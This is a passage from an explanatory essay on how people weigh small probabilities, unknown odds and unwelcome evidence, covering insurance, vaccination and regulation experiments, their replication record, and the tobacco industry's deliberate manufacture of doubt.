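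The same formula gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.67. An 80% chance of losing 4,000 therefore feels roughly like losing 2,700, which is why it looks better than losing 3,000 for certain. The weight changes fastest near 0% and 100%. Cutting a risk from 55% to 50% lowers its weight by about 0.03, while cutting it from 5% to zero lowers it by 0.11.

The weighting curve predicts that people will pay more than the average loss to avoid an unlikely harm, so it doesn't by itself explain why anyone ignores one. In the 1992 experiment, students avoided the gamble in 80% of their choices about unlikely losses and took it in 87% of those about likely ones. At most, the curve explains why people are reluctant to pay for protection against harms they already believe are likely.

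Even this reluctance may be weaker when people think they are buying protection. In the first experiment in *Exaggerated Risk* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2009), some students chose whether to insure their luggage, while others faced gambles with the same losses and odds. As the loss became more likely, the share of cautious choices fell from 90% to 17% among those gambling, but only from 100% to 60% among those buying insurance. People deciding about insurance gave too much weight to medium and fairly large probabilities as well as to small ones. Each group had only 15 students, but the result is a good reason not to assume that people treat precautions like gambles.

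### Precautions that might not work

Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, studied how much people would pay for insurance that might not pay out after a loss. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a one in 200 chance of burning down each year. The median price the students would pay was $700 a year for full cover, but $500 for an otherwise identical policy with a 1% chance that the insurer would refuse the claim after a fire.

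The average yearly loss from fire is $625, so the second policy is worth about $619 on average. Most of the students would have turned it down at that price. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain such a large drop. Under one standard assumption about how people value money, someone willing to pay $700 for full cover should be willing to pay about $693 for the imperfect policy. Professional money managers were nearly as wary as the students and wanted a 25% discount on insurance for an international investment.

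These questions were hypothetical, but *An Incentive-Compatible Experiment on Probabilistic Insurance* repeated the test with real money, and its 181 participants also offered sharply less as the chance of non-payment rose. In the Philippines, Biener, Landmann and Santana found that a known 10% risk of non-payment reduced the share of people buying insurance by 17 percentage points (*Contract Nonperformance Risk and Uncertainty in Insurance Markets*). Some of that reduction was sensible, because participants started with 210, paid 50 for the insurance and stood to lose 150, so anyone whose claim failed would be left with 10. The Stanford result is harder to defend because the added risk was so small.

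Wakker and colleagues point out that most precautions resemble the imperfect policy. Burglar alarms, medical check-ups and new tyres make a harm less likely without ruling it out. In 1983, cryoprecipitate would have exposed patients with haemophilia to far fewer donors but could not have guaranteed them clean blood. If people pay a large premium to eliminate a risk, they will undervalue measures like these and give too much weight to the objection that nobody can promise they will work. A precaution that works 99% of the time has almost the same action threshold as a perfect one.

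People are more willing to accept a precaution that always leaves a little of the damage than one that has a small chance of failing. Wakker and colleagues asked 57 business students about an insurance policy that would always pay 99% of the claim and one that had a 99% chance of paying all of it. Both pay the same on average. The median student would pay 95% of the full price for the first and 50% for the second.

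The preference for eliminating risk can also lead people to spend too much. In a Russian roulette example that Kahneman and Tversky took from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, most people think they would pay more to remove the only bullet from a revolver than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three. Both changes reduce the chance of death by one in six, and the player with four bullets should, if anything, pay more, because money is worth less to someone who is more likely to die. A regulator with the same preference might spend heavily to remove the last trace of one chemical while neglecting a larger reduction in the risk from another.

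### Are small chances ignored or exaggerated?

The weighting curve describes very small probabilities poorly. Tversky and Kahneman said only that it was a reasonable fit between 5% and 95%. If it continued in the same way towards zero, people would buy full insurance against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even at a bad price. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) point out in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* that people do not do this.

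Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, found in a series of laboratory studies that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One of their explanations was that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold, which means they treat a small chance as zero. Buffon proposed this as a deliberate rule, but the participants seemed to do it without stating a rule.

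The finding has not held up as a general rule. In *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, Laury, McInnes and Swarthout tried to remove features of the earlier experiments that might have produced it. When they kept the average loss constant and the price proportional to it, people bought *more* insurance against the less likely losses.

Such results contradict each other partly because people differ in how they respond to small probabilities. *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, a 1993 paper by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey, describes an experiment in which participants bid real money for insurance against losses of various probabilities. When the chance of loss was 1%, the bids split into two groups. Some people bid nothing, and many others bid far more than the average loss.

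*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found the same split with large sums at stake and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Averaging these amounts hides the split. If half of a group ignores a risk and the other half pays four times the expected loss, the average payment is twice the expected loss, and the group appears to exaggerate the risk moderately although nobody in it exaggerates moderately.

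Some experiments find no group that ignores the risk. In *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes*, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) had 99 students in the Netherlands bet on which number would come out of a bag, with €300 at stake and the odds unknown. About a third were close to neutral, and the rest gave unlikely events too much weight, especially when they stood to lose money. The students also gave unlikely events more weight when they judged them separately than when they judged them as parts of a larger event, so listing five ways a disaster could happen may frighten people more than giving one total probability.

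Outside the laboratory, people insure heavily against some rare losses and hardly at all against others. According to Epper and Fehr-Duda, nearly 60% of the major natural catastrophes between 1960 and 2011 were uninsured, yet American air passengers in the 1950s and 1960s bought overpriced life insurance for a single flight from vending machines. Epper and Fehr-Duda suggest that the difference is timing, since a flight is over within hours but an earthquake may come at any time in the next century. They argue that people allow for whatever else could go wrong before a distant event, which makes the event itself seem less important. In their model, people give a rare disaster too much weight when it is close and can give it too little when it is far off. The theory is plausible and fits slow risks well, but the insurance figures alone can't confirm it. People may also go uninsured because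 they are short of money or expect the government to help them after an earthquake.

### Learning about rare events by experience

People tend to give rare events too little weight when they judge a risk from what they have seen. Most people outside experiments have to judge risks this way, whereas experimenters usually tell people the odds. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, compared the two situations. Some students read a description of two options, such as losing 3 for certain or having a 10% chance of losing 32. Others weren't told the odds and learned about the options by pressing buttons, with each press showing one outcome. The sure loss of 3 was chosen by 64% of the students who read the description and 28% of those who pressed buttons.

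The students typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times. A student who pressed the risky button seven times had a 48% chance of never seeing the big loss. Many students therefore never saw it, and took its absence as evidence that it didn't exist. Similarly, a family living where there is a 1% chance of a flood each year has a 74% chance of seeing no flood in 30 years, so they can learn little about the risk from their own experience.

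People also give rare events too little weight when they choose repeatedly and see the results each time, so small samples only partly explain the problem. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, note evidence that people in this position also ignore stated probabilities. Stating a risk as its probability over a longer period, such as the length of a mortgage, may therefore help only for a time, and it is uncertain how long any benefit lasts.

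Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, observe that careless drivers conclude they are unusually skilled because they make trip after trip without an accident. News reports can instead make risks seem larger. Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from various causes, and the respondents overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which killed about 15 times as many. These respondents had misjudged the probabilities, which is a different mistake from knowing a probability and giving it the wrong weight.

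### Probability neglect

People sometimes react to how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is, which is called probability neglect. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment with a 1% or 99% chance of either losing $20 or getting a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it.

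The median price people would pay to avoid losing $20 rose from $1 to $18 as the chance of the loss went from 1% to 99%. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. People would therefore pay more to avoid the shock when the chance was 1%, but more to avoid losing the money when it was 99%. In another of their experiments, most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but 65% preferred the kiss when there was a 1% chance of getting either.

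Cass Sunstein applied the idea to regulation in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He asked law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and half the students also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. With the plain description, students offered an average of $71 to remove the smaller risk and $194 to remove the larger. With the unpleasant description, the averages were $133 and $241, so students still offered more to remove the larger risk, but less than twice as much for a risk ten times as large.

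Probability neglect predicts that people will overreact to remote but frightening harms. That could explain why frightened people demand proof of safety, but it can't explain why people wait for proof of such harms before acting. Judging by the median prices, reducing the chance of a shock from 99% to 1% is worth only $3, while removing the last 1% is worth $7. Someone who feels that way won't be much reassured to hear that a vaccine's side effects are extremely rare, and will want to know that they never happen.

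### Have these findings replicated?

Kahneman and Tversky's original choices have replicated well. For *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave them to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. The original pattern appeared in 94% of the questions, though the effects were often smaller. The questions were still hypothetical, so the results show what people say they would choose, not necessarily what they would do with their own money.

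Researchers disagree more about what the choices mean. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) and concluded that the effect is fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and when the middle prize is close to the top one, as 2,400 is to 2,500 in Kahneman and Tversky's version. Some other designs produce the opposite effect.

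Christina McGranaghan and colleagues raised a more basic objection to the common-ratio effect in a 2024 paper in the *American Economic Review*. Dividing both probabilities by four also shrinks the difference in value between the two options, so careless or random answers have more influence. People may then appear to change their preference when they have only become less consistent. To avoid this problem, the researchers asked 900 people to value each option instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic preference of the kind Kahneman and Tversky had inferred. The effect returned when the same people made ordinary choices. This is a serious challenge, although random answers would normally pull a group towards an even split, not past it to the 65% that Kahneman and Tversky found.

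Certainty may still be special to a minority. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) offered 76 students gambles between a smaller and a larger prize, such as $10 and $30. For each gamble, they found what chance of winning $30, with nothing otherwise, the student considered equally good. Expected utility theory predicts that this chance falls in a straight line as the $10 becomes more likely, and it did until the $10 was almost certain. Then about 40% of the students departed from the line, in the opposite direction to the one the weighting curve predicts. 38% even gave answers implying that they valued the smaller prize for certain above a gamble that would pay at least as much. Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that these students simply liked certainty, and that the weighting curve in earlier experiments may partly have been a by-product of comparing every gamble with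 a sure amount.

Probability neglect has a worse replication record. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 well-known psychology experiments in dozens of countries, included the choice between cash and a kiss. With around 7,000 participants, compared with 40 in the original experiment, the effect disappeared, and the very small remaining difference was in the opposite direction. The project didn't repeat the electric shock experiment. Thorsten Pachur and colleagues found some independent support for the general idea in 2014, when people choosing between medicines paid less attention to the probabilities of side effects than to those of equivalent losses of money. Probability neglect probably occurs with some frightening outcomes, but the kiss experiment is no longer good evidence for it.

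Even sound laboratory effects may be of little use in predicting what a particular person will do. *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* (Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor, 2019) measured probability weighting, preference for certainty and other risk attitudes in 1,730 people, and used these measurements in 17 models to predict the same people's insurance choices. All the models predicted poorly, often worse than random guesses.

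### Which of these effects could explain a demand for proof?

In nearly all of these experiments, people knew the odds or could have found them out, and nobody asked for better evidence. People who prefer a sure 3,000 to a gamble want a certain outcome, whereas someone who demands proof that a chemical is harmful wants certain knowledge and may be willing to gamble with the outcome. The certainty effect for gains therefore only resembles a demand for proof, and the 80% who took the sure 3,000 are not evidence that people need proof before they act.

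The experiments on losses are more relevant. People who dislike accepting a sure loss to prevent a probable one have a motive to ask for proof, because asking postpones the sure loss. This explanation fits cases where people privately think the harm is likely, as British officials did when they wrote "Almost certainly yes" in the leaflet for blood donors. But the experiments can't show that a dislike of sure losses influenced the officials, because the participants were gambling with their own imaginary money, while the officials were deciding about other people's lives, and withdrawal was risky too.

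People's dislike of imperfect insurance is directly relevant to demands for proof that a *precaution* will work. When people demand proof of the harm, the best candidate explanations are that they treat a small chance as zero or have learned from uneventful experience. Someone who has rounded a 1% risk down to nothing, or has lived with it for 30 years without incident, will sincerely believe there is nothing to act on until someone proves otherwise. Many of the experiments include such people, but they also include people who pay far too much for protection, and the same public warning reaches both groups.

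To help separate these explanations from an objection to the evidence, we can ask people what they would do if everyone agreed that the chance of harm was 5%. If they would still refuse a cheap and effective precaution, they are giving the 5% too little weight. If they would take it but won't accept 5% or any other estimate, their problem is with not knowing the odds.

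## Does not knowing the odds make people more cautious or less?

Not knowing the odds can make people more or less cautious, depending mostly on whether they see the danger or the precaution as the unknown. Ambiguity aversion, a preference for options whose probabilities are known, is less common than economists long assumed. It may lead people to demand proof before acting, but it often makes them favour precautions.

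### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, posed the problem as a choice between two urns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). The first urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second also contains 100 red and black balls, but nobody says how many of each. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred to draw from the first urn when a red ball would win them $100, and also when a black ball would.

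No single probability fits both choices. Someone who prefers the first urn when red wins seems to think the chance of red in the second urn is below 50%. If they also prefer the first urn when black wins, they seem to think the chance of black in the second is below 50% too. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

In Ellsberg's better-known version, a single urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if red were more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black were more likely.

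Ellsberg tried these questions on economists and decision theorists, who had time to think about them. Some, including Leonard Savage, whose theory the choices violate, stuck to their choices even after seeing the conflict. A minority consistently preferred the unknown odds, a preference Ellsberg thought just as reasonable.

He suggested that people consider both their best estimate of the odds and the worst odds they think possible, and settle somewhere in between. For the bet on black, the best estimate is a one-third chance of winning and the worst case is no chance at all. Someone who settles halfway between these treats black as a one-sixth chance, and so prefers red, which has a known one-third chance. Choosing the option with the best worst case is the extreme version of this rule, which gives the best estimate no weight.

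### How common is ambiguity aversion?

Ellsberg's questions were all about winning money at moderate odds. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested 501 people on a wider set of bets, with about 70 people facing each bet. Each person chose between a bag of coloured chips with known proportions and a bag with unknown ones. Participants picked their own colour before they knew the rules, so they had no reason to suspect the experimenters of rigging the unknown bag against them.

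| Bet, with €20 at stake | Chose unknown odds (everyone) | Chose unknown odds (people who weren't neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning | 39% | 15% |
| 10% chance of winning | 58% | 71% |
| 50% chance of losing | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance of losing | 63% | 28% |

In a second task, between 63% and 78% of people were close to neutral in these four bets. The rest disliked unknown odds for likely gains and unlikely losses, and preferred them for unlikely gains and likely losses. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the same fourfold pattern when the uncertainty was about stock indices.

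The last row is the most relevant to precautions against unlikely harms and the hardest to interpret. A clear majority of the whole group chose the unknown odds of losing, but most of the 25 people with a definite preference avoided them. These results can't support a general claim that people fear unknown dangers more than known ones.

Enke and Graeber (2019), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, attribute much of the pattern to the difficulty of thinking about vague odds. In their experiments with 2,800 participants, people who were unsure how to answer leaned towards treating all possible outcomes as equally likely, which means 50:50 when there are two. A vague 10% then feels larger than a plain 10%, and a vague 90% feels smaller, so vagueness should make an unlikely disaster more worrying and a likely one less so. When the experimenters divided the same gambles into ten outcomes instead of two,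 answers shifted downwards, as the theory predicts. The theory can't explain Ellsberg's first choice, though, because the odds there are already 50:50.

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, varied the share of red cards in a version of Ellsberg's three-colour problem until people were indifferent between the bets. They had expected ambiguity aversion to explain the results, but the best prediction was that people treat the two unknown colours as equally likely. They also note earlier evidence that the aversion is weaker when people see an unknown option without a known one beside it. According to the review *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), studies that try to link these attitudes to behaviour outside the laboratory have had mixed results.

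### Which option has the unknown odds?

People who dislike unknown odds may become more or less cautious, depending on which option seems to have them. Suppose the best estimate is that leaving a food preservative on the market has a 10% chance of causing 100 deaths, but credible estimates run from 2% to 18%. Regulators know from long experience that banning it would cause 12 deaths from food poisoning. Using the best estimate, leaving it on sale causes 10 deaths on average, so it is the better choice. A regulator who instead uses 14%, halfway between the best estimate and the worst, expects 14 deaths and bans the preservative.

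Now suppose the preservative is the familiar option, and regulators know it will cause 12 deaths. A new substitute would prevent those deaths, but the best estimate is that it has a 10% chance of causing 100 others, and the estimates again run from 2% to 18%. Using the best estimate, switching would save two lives on average. But the same regulator counts the substitute as 14 deaths, so it keeps the preservative until somebody produces better evidence.

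The regulator has the same attitude and the same numbers in both cases. In the first, ambiguity aversion leads to a precaution that the best estimate doesn't justify, and in the second it delays one that the best estimate supports. In 1983, British doctors knew a good deal about deaths from bleeding and very little about AIDS, so ambiguity aversion would if anything have favoured withdrawing Factor VIII. It could explain the delay only if officials saw the effects of losing the treatment as more uncertain than the risk of AIDS.

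Often both options are uncertain, as with a new vaccine against a new disease. Courbage and Peter (2021), in *On the effect of uncertainty on personal vaccination decisions*, modelled that choice for people who are averse to ambiguity. Uncertainty about the vaccine's side effects or effectiveness always made them less likely to get vaccinated. Uncertainty about the disease could make them more or less likely to, even though it would seem to favour the vaccine.

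This is because some people particularly dislike the thought of having both side effects and the disease. When they imagine a higher chance of catching the disease, that combination seems more likely and the vaccine looks worse. The result also depends on assuming that the vaccine lowers the chance of illness by a fixed number of percentage points. If it removed a fixed share of the risk instead, a more pessimistic view of the disease would usually make the vaccine more attractive.

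### Do uncertain risks attract too much regulation?

People buying insurance usually see the hazard as the unknown and the policy as the safe option, so ambiguity aversion should make them pay more when the odds are unclear. *Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance* (Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial, 2021) tested this on more than 4,000 American adults. Each participant owned an imaginary machine that would pay $5 in real money unless it broke, and said how much they would pay to insure it. Sometimes they knew the exact chance of damage, such as 10%, and sometimes only a range, such as 1% to 19%.

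Participants offered more to avoid a risk when they knew only the range of its possible probabilities. The extra amount was as much as 100% of the average loss when damage was unlikely and the range was wide, and it shrank as damage became more likely. The extra amount was about the same whether or not participants knew that every figure in the range was equally likely, so they may have been reacting to a complicated description as much as to missing information. People who paid the most to avoid known risks tended to add less for unknown ones, so one group of generally timid people can't account for both the high payments for known risks and the extra for unknown ones.

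Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, argue that such reactions push governments to regulate uncertain risks too heavily. They surveyed Americans about traces of medicines in tap water, the chemical BPA in plastic bottles, and the weedkiller atrazine. People who weren't sure whether BPA affected them would pay an average of $174 a year to eliminate the risk, compared with $205 among those who thought it did and $60 among those who thought it didn't. For atrazine, the figures were $168, $229 and $83.

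At $10 million per death prevented, the average payments would make sense only if each of these three risks killed about 5,000 Americans a year, roughly as many as die from injuries at work. The available evidence suggests far fewer deaths. The World Health Organization found that drinking water typically contains medicines at less than a thousandth of the smallest dose that has a medical effect.

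These surveys are better evidence of general alarm than of ambiguity aversion. Someone who thinks atrazine is as likely to affect them as not might reasonably offer $156, halfway between the other two groups' offers, and the unsure group offered only $12 more than that. The gap was larger for BPA. The payments were also hypothetical, and respondents to the atrazine question read that the chemical had caused birth defects in laboratory animals, so they may have been thinking of harms other than death.

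Viscusi and colleagues also argue that avoiding uncertain options prevents people from learning. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while the other has an unknown success rate that is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Both have a 50% chance of succeeding at first. But if the unknown option succeeds, its chance of succeeding again rises to two thirds, and if it fails, you can switch to the known one. Trying the unknown option first therefore produces 1.08 successes on average over two rounds, compared with 1 for choosing the known option both times.

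The unknown option does better even if the first failure is fatal, because surviving one round suggests that the odds are good. The chance of surviving both rounds is one in three with the unknown option and one in four with the known one. But the two gambles are equally dangerous at the start, so the comparison doesn't justify keeping an uncertain hazard when a safer alternative exists. Switching also helps only if the harm shows up quickly, which it doesn't with asbestos.

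Viscusi and colleagues argue that governments do overreact, pointing out that American agencies often use the upper end of the estimated range of risk. In a sample of 99 hazardous waste sites, the median cost of cleanup was about $10.9 billion for each case of cancer prevented, which is a serious misuse of money. But they admit that their own three examples didn't lead to heavy regulation. The US government monitors atrazine, has banned BPA in baby bottles, and has done nothing about medicines in tap water. Public worry over an uncertain risk doesn't reliably lead to new laws, and we can't tell from one costly programme how often it does.

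### Refusing a vaccine that lowers the total risk

Missing information has a different effect when the precaution might kill someone. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Vaccination lowers the total risk as long as it kills fewer than 10 in 10,000, but most people would accept the vaccine only if it killed well below 9 in 10,000. Ritov and Baron attributed this to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting.

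People became even more reluctant to vaccinate when they read that some children belonged to a "risk group" for dying from the vaccine and that no test could identify them, although the overall chance of death was the same as before. Waiting had no value, because nobody could find out whether their child was in the group. Ritov and Baron found no effect when the risk group was for dying from the disease instead. Ambiguity aversion alone would have made people more willing to vaccinate in that version. Participants counted missing information against acting but ignored it when it concerned the danger of doing nothing, which is very close to a one-sided demand for proof.

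There is some evidence of omission bias in real decisions. *Omission bias and pertussis vaccination* (1994) reports a survey of 103 people about the whooping cough vaccine. Of these, 43 had refused it for their children or said they would. They were more likely to think the vaccine was more dangerous than the disease, but they also showed more omission bias than other respondents with the same beliefs about the danger. Only about half of the people contacted replied, and the survey can't show that the bias caused the refusals.

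Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether research on vaccination choices shows either an omission or a bias. A parent who considers a vaccine and turns it down has made a deliberate choice. Someone who accepts only 5 vaccine deaths in 10,000 may doubt that the vaccine works as well as the experimenter says, and allow a margin for error.

FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* records a 2020 replication, with 313 participants, of a 1991 experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron. In both studies, people judged harm caused by acting as more immoral than the same harm caused by failing to act. That result doesn't settle the dispute about vaccines, because judging a stranger's behaviour is different from protecting your own child. Omission bias is also far from universal. In one of the original stories, a man either recommends a dish that will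 make his rival ill or lets the rival order it unprompted. Only 10 of 33 people thought recommending it was worse, and none thought it was better. Jiménez, Tehrani and Mesoudi, in *No Evidence that Omission and Confirmation Biases Affect the Perception and Recall*, found no sign that the bias changes how people perceive or remember information about vaccines.

### When experts disagree

Experts can leave the odds unclear by all giving the same wide range, or by each giving a different precise figure. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) compared the two in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*. They asked 61 engineering students in Paris how large a sure loss would be as bad as a risk of losing €1,000. In one version, two experts both put the risk at 10%. In another, both said between 0% and 20%. In a third, one said 0% and the other 20%.

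The midpoint of the experts' estimates was 10% in all three versions, but the students would have paid an average of €146 for protection when both experts said 10%, €221 when both were unsure and gave the same range, and €102 when they contradicted each other.

Baillon and colleagues think this is because an expert who says 0% sounds more certain than one who says 20%. If students believe the more certain expert, the risk seems smaller than 10%. For the same reason, a loss should seem more than 90% likely when one expert says 80% and the other says 100%. A second experiment, with 61 students in Rotterdam, supported this only weakly, since they put the chance in that case at 91% on average when asked directly. They again treated a 10% risk as more serious when the experts agreed on a range, but this time they found conflicting estimates no more reassuring than two experts both saying 10%.

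Both experiments used imaginary money, and earlier studies comparing ranges with conflicting forecasts had mixed results. Viscusi and colleagues cite work in which people who heard conflicting experts moved towards the worst case instead. If Baillon and colleagues are right, experts can gain influence by hiding their doubts. A company that wants to delay a precaution against an unlikely harm would then do better to find one scientist who says there is no risk than to persuade every scientist to admit uncertainty.

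## Why do people demand more proof of some risks than of others?

People often ask for more proof of a risk when they would dislike having to act on it. This is an alternative to the explanations considered so far, such as a habit of treating small chances as zero. Such a habit should affect how someone views any two equally unlikely harms, so it can't explain why the same person dismisses one and worries about the other.

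On 21 December 2004, a US government task force recommended that importing prescription drugs from Canada remain illegal, because it "could not be sure" that the drugs would be safe. The next day, the US Forest Service decided it could not be sure that logging would harm the environment, and dropped a requirement to prepare environmental impact statements for its forest plans. *SCAMming environmental policy*, by the sociologist William Freudenburg, compares the two decisions. Uncertainty alone can't justify either decision, because it supports the opposite one just as well. Both could still be defensible, since the agencies had different duties and the standard of proof should depend on the stakes.

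### Closer scrutiny for bad news

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, according to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the first group got good news and the second got bad news. The people who got bad news watched the strip for much longer before accepting the result.

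Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence from a series of cards, and let them stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. The cards suggested that the student was unintelligent. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while people who liked the student kept going, apparently hoping for more favourable information. Ditto and Lopez called this motivated scepticism, which means examining evidence more critically when it points to an unwelcome conclusion.

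Some extra scrutiny of bad news is sensible, though. Suppose one person in 100 has the deficiency and the test is right 95% of the time. Someone with a bad result then has only a 16% chance of having the deficiency, while someone with a good result has about a one in 1,900 chance. Repeating the test after a bad result therefore makes sense even for a person with no preference about the answer. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe a similar pattern in how people look harder for faults in arguments that contradict what they already believe. Kunda (1990) distinguishes reasoning that aims at accuracy from reasoning that aims at a particular conclusion, but an experimenter can't easily tell which kind leads someone to check a result twice.

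The people who got good news took the greater risk, because they stopped looking at a strip that might have turned green a minute later. A regulator can miss a real harm in the same way by accepting the first reassuring study of a product and sending every worrying one back for more work.

### Disliking the solution

People may also reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) had American Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about a solution based on a carbon tax or other government regulation, and others about a free-market solution such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market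 solution (Duke University, *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions*, 2014). The Democrats' answers did not depend on which solution they read about.

A general dislike of uncertainty can't explain this result, because both groups of Republicans read the same forecast and only the proposed remedy differed. The effect wasn't limited to one party either. In another experiment, about violent home break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

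These experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each, and only some participants in the climate experiment were Republicans. If each group had included 30 Republicans, the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 10 to 56 percentage points. Duke University reported that the researchers wanted larger samples. Part of the effect may also have an innocent explanation, since someone who reads a warning next to a proposal for a carbon tax might guess that a campaigner wrote both and trust the warning less.

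*Not My Pandemic* applied the idea to COVID-19 in an experiment with 438 Americans. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the material emphasised government regulation. Liberals became less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when the material emphasised market solutions. Authorisation is a policy question, so this doesn't show that liberals changed their view of the danger. The experiment supports the original finding more clearly for conservatives than for liberals.

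Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy, especially among Republicans and independents. This could be because people who doubt the problem see no need for the policy, but, as Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge, opposition to the policy could instead be causing the doubt. Surveys can't settle which explanation is right.

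Other research on politics and evidence has had mixed success. FORRT's *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends* records that a 2018 experiment on how partisans interpret climate data failed to replicate in 2024. That experiment didn't vary the solution, so its failure is weak evidence against Campbell and Kay's result. Kahan, who studies how people defend their groups' beliefs, argues more broadly that many methods of measuring motivated reasoning are "plainly not valid". Disliking a solution probably makes some people more sceptical of the problem, but the 33-point gap is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

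### Uneven standards without a motive

Some people demand proof because they expect science to provide it. Rabinovich and Morton (2012), in *Unquestioned Answers or Unanswered Questions*, compared people who saw science as a search for absolute truth with people who saw it as a continuing debate. In one experiment they measured these beliefs, and in another they encouraged one view or the other. Messages about climate change that admitted a lot of uncertainty were more persuasive to people who saw science as a debate, and these people were even more willing to act after such messages than after ones that admitted less.

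The second experiment changed the beliefs directly, so it is fairly good evidence that they affect how people respond. But it measured willingness to act, and people don't always do what they say they will. Someone who expects final answers from science should demand proof of every risk, including the ones that worry them. If they want certainty about the risks of climate change but not about those of vaccines, their view of science can't be the whole explanation.

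People can also demand more proof of a risk because the cost of preventing it is easier to measure than the harm it might cause. The European Environment Agency observes that policymakers often respond to an early warning only after somebody has estimated the cost of doing nothing. A precaution usually has a clear price and it is obvious who will pay, while the harm it prevents may fall on many people years later. An official who asks for firm figures on both will therefore get the cost of the precaution much sooner, even if the official favours neither side.

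Fuel companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. The American researcher Herbert Needleman later measured the lead in children's baby teeth and linked low exposures to lower IQ. Economists could then estimate the lost earnings, at 2% to 3% of lifetime income for each IQ point, and their work helped to persuade the Reagan administration to phase lead out. The European Environment Agency puts the damage at €1.50 for each gram of lead emitted in a city. Petrol contained about a gram per litre until the 1970s, so each litre burned in a city did about €1.50 of harm. That figure depends heavily on how economists value future income, but lead was certainly doing damage in the decades before anyone calculated it.

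### How companies manufacture doubt

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty deliberately exaggerated by a party that gains from delay. The best evidence for it comes from tobacco industry documents, which became public after leaks and lawsuits. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, chief lawyer of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo about the US Surgeon General's upcoming report on smoking. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats it as evidence that senior executives already knew smoking was dangerous.

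Six years later, a Brown & Williamson proposal suggested using cigarette advertisements to answer the industry's critics. The proposal included the line "Doubt is our product", because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" that the public had heard about smoking and disease, and a way of "establishing a controversy", according to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. In 1972 Fred Panzer, who did public relations for the industry's Tobacco Institute, wrote that for nearly twenty years its strategy had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging scientific research as the only way to resolve the question, according to SourceWatch.

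*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) showed from internal documents that the tobacco industry's lawyers helped choose which scientific projects it funded.

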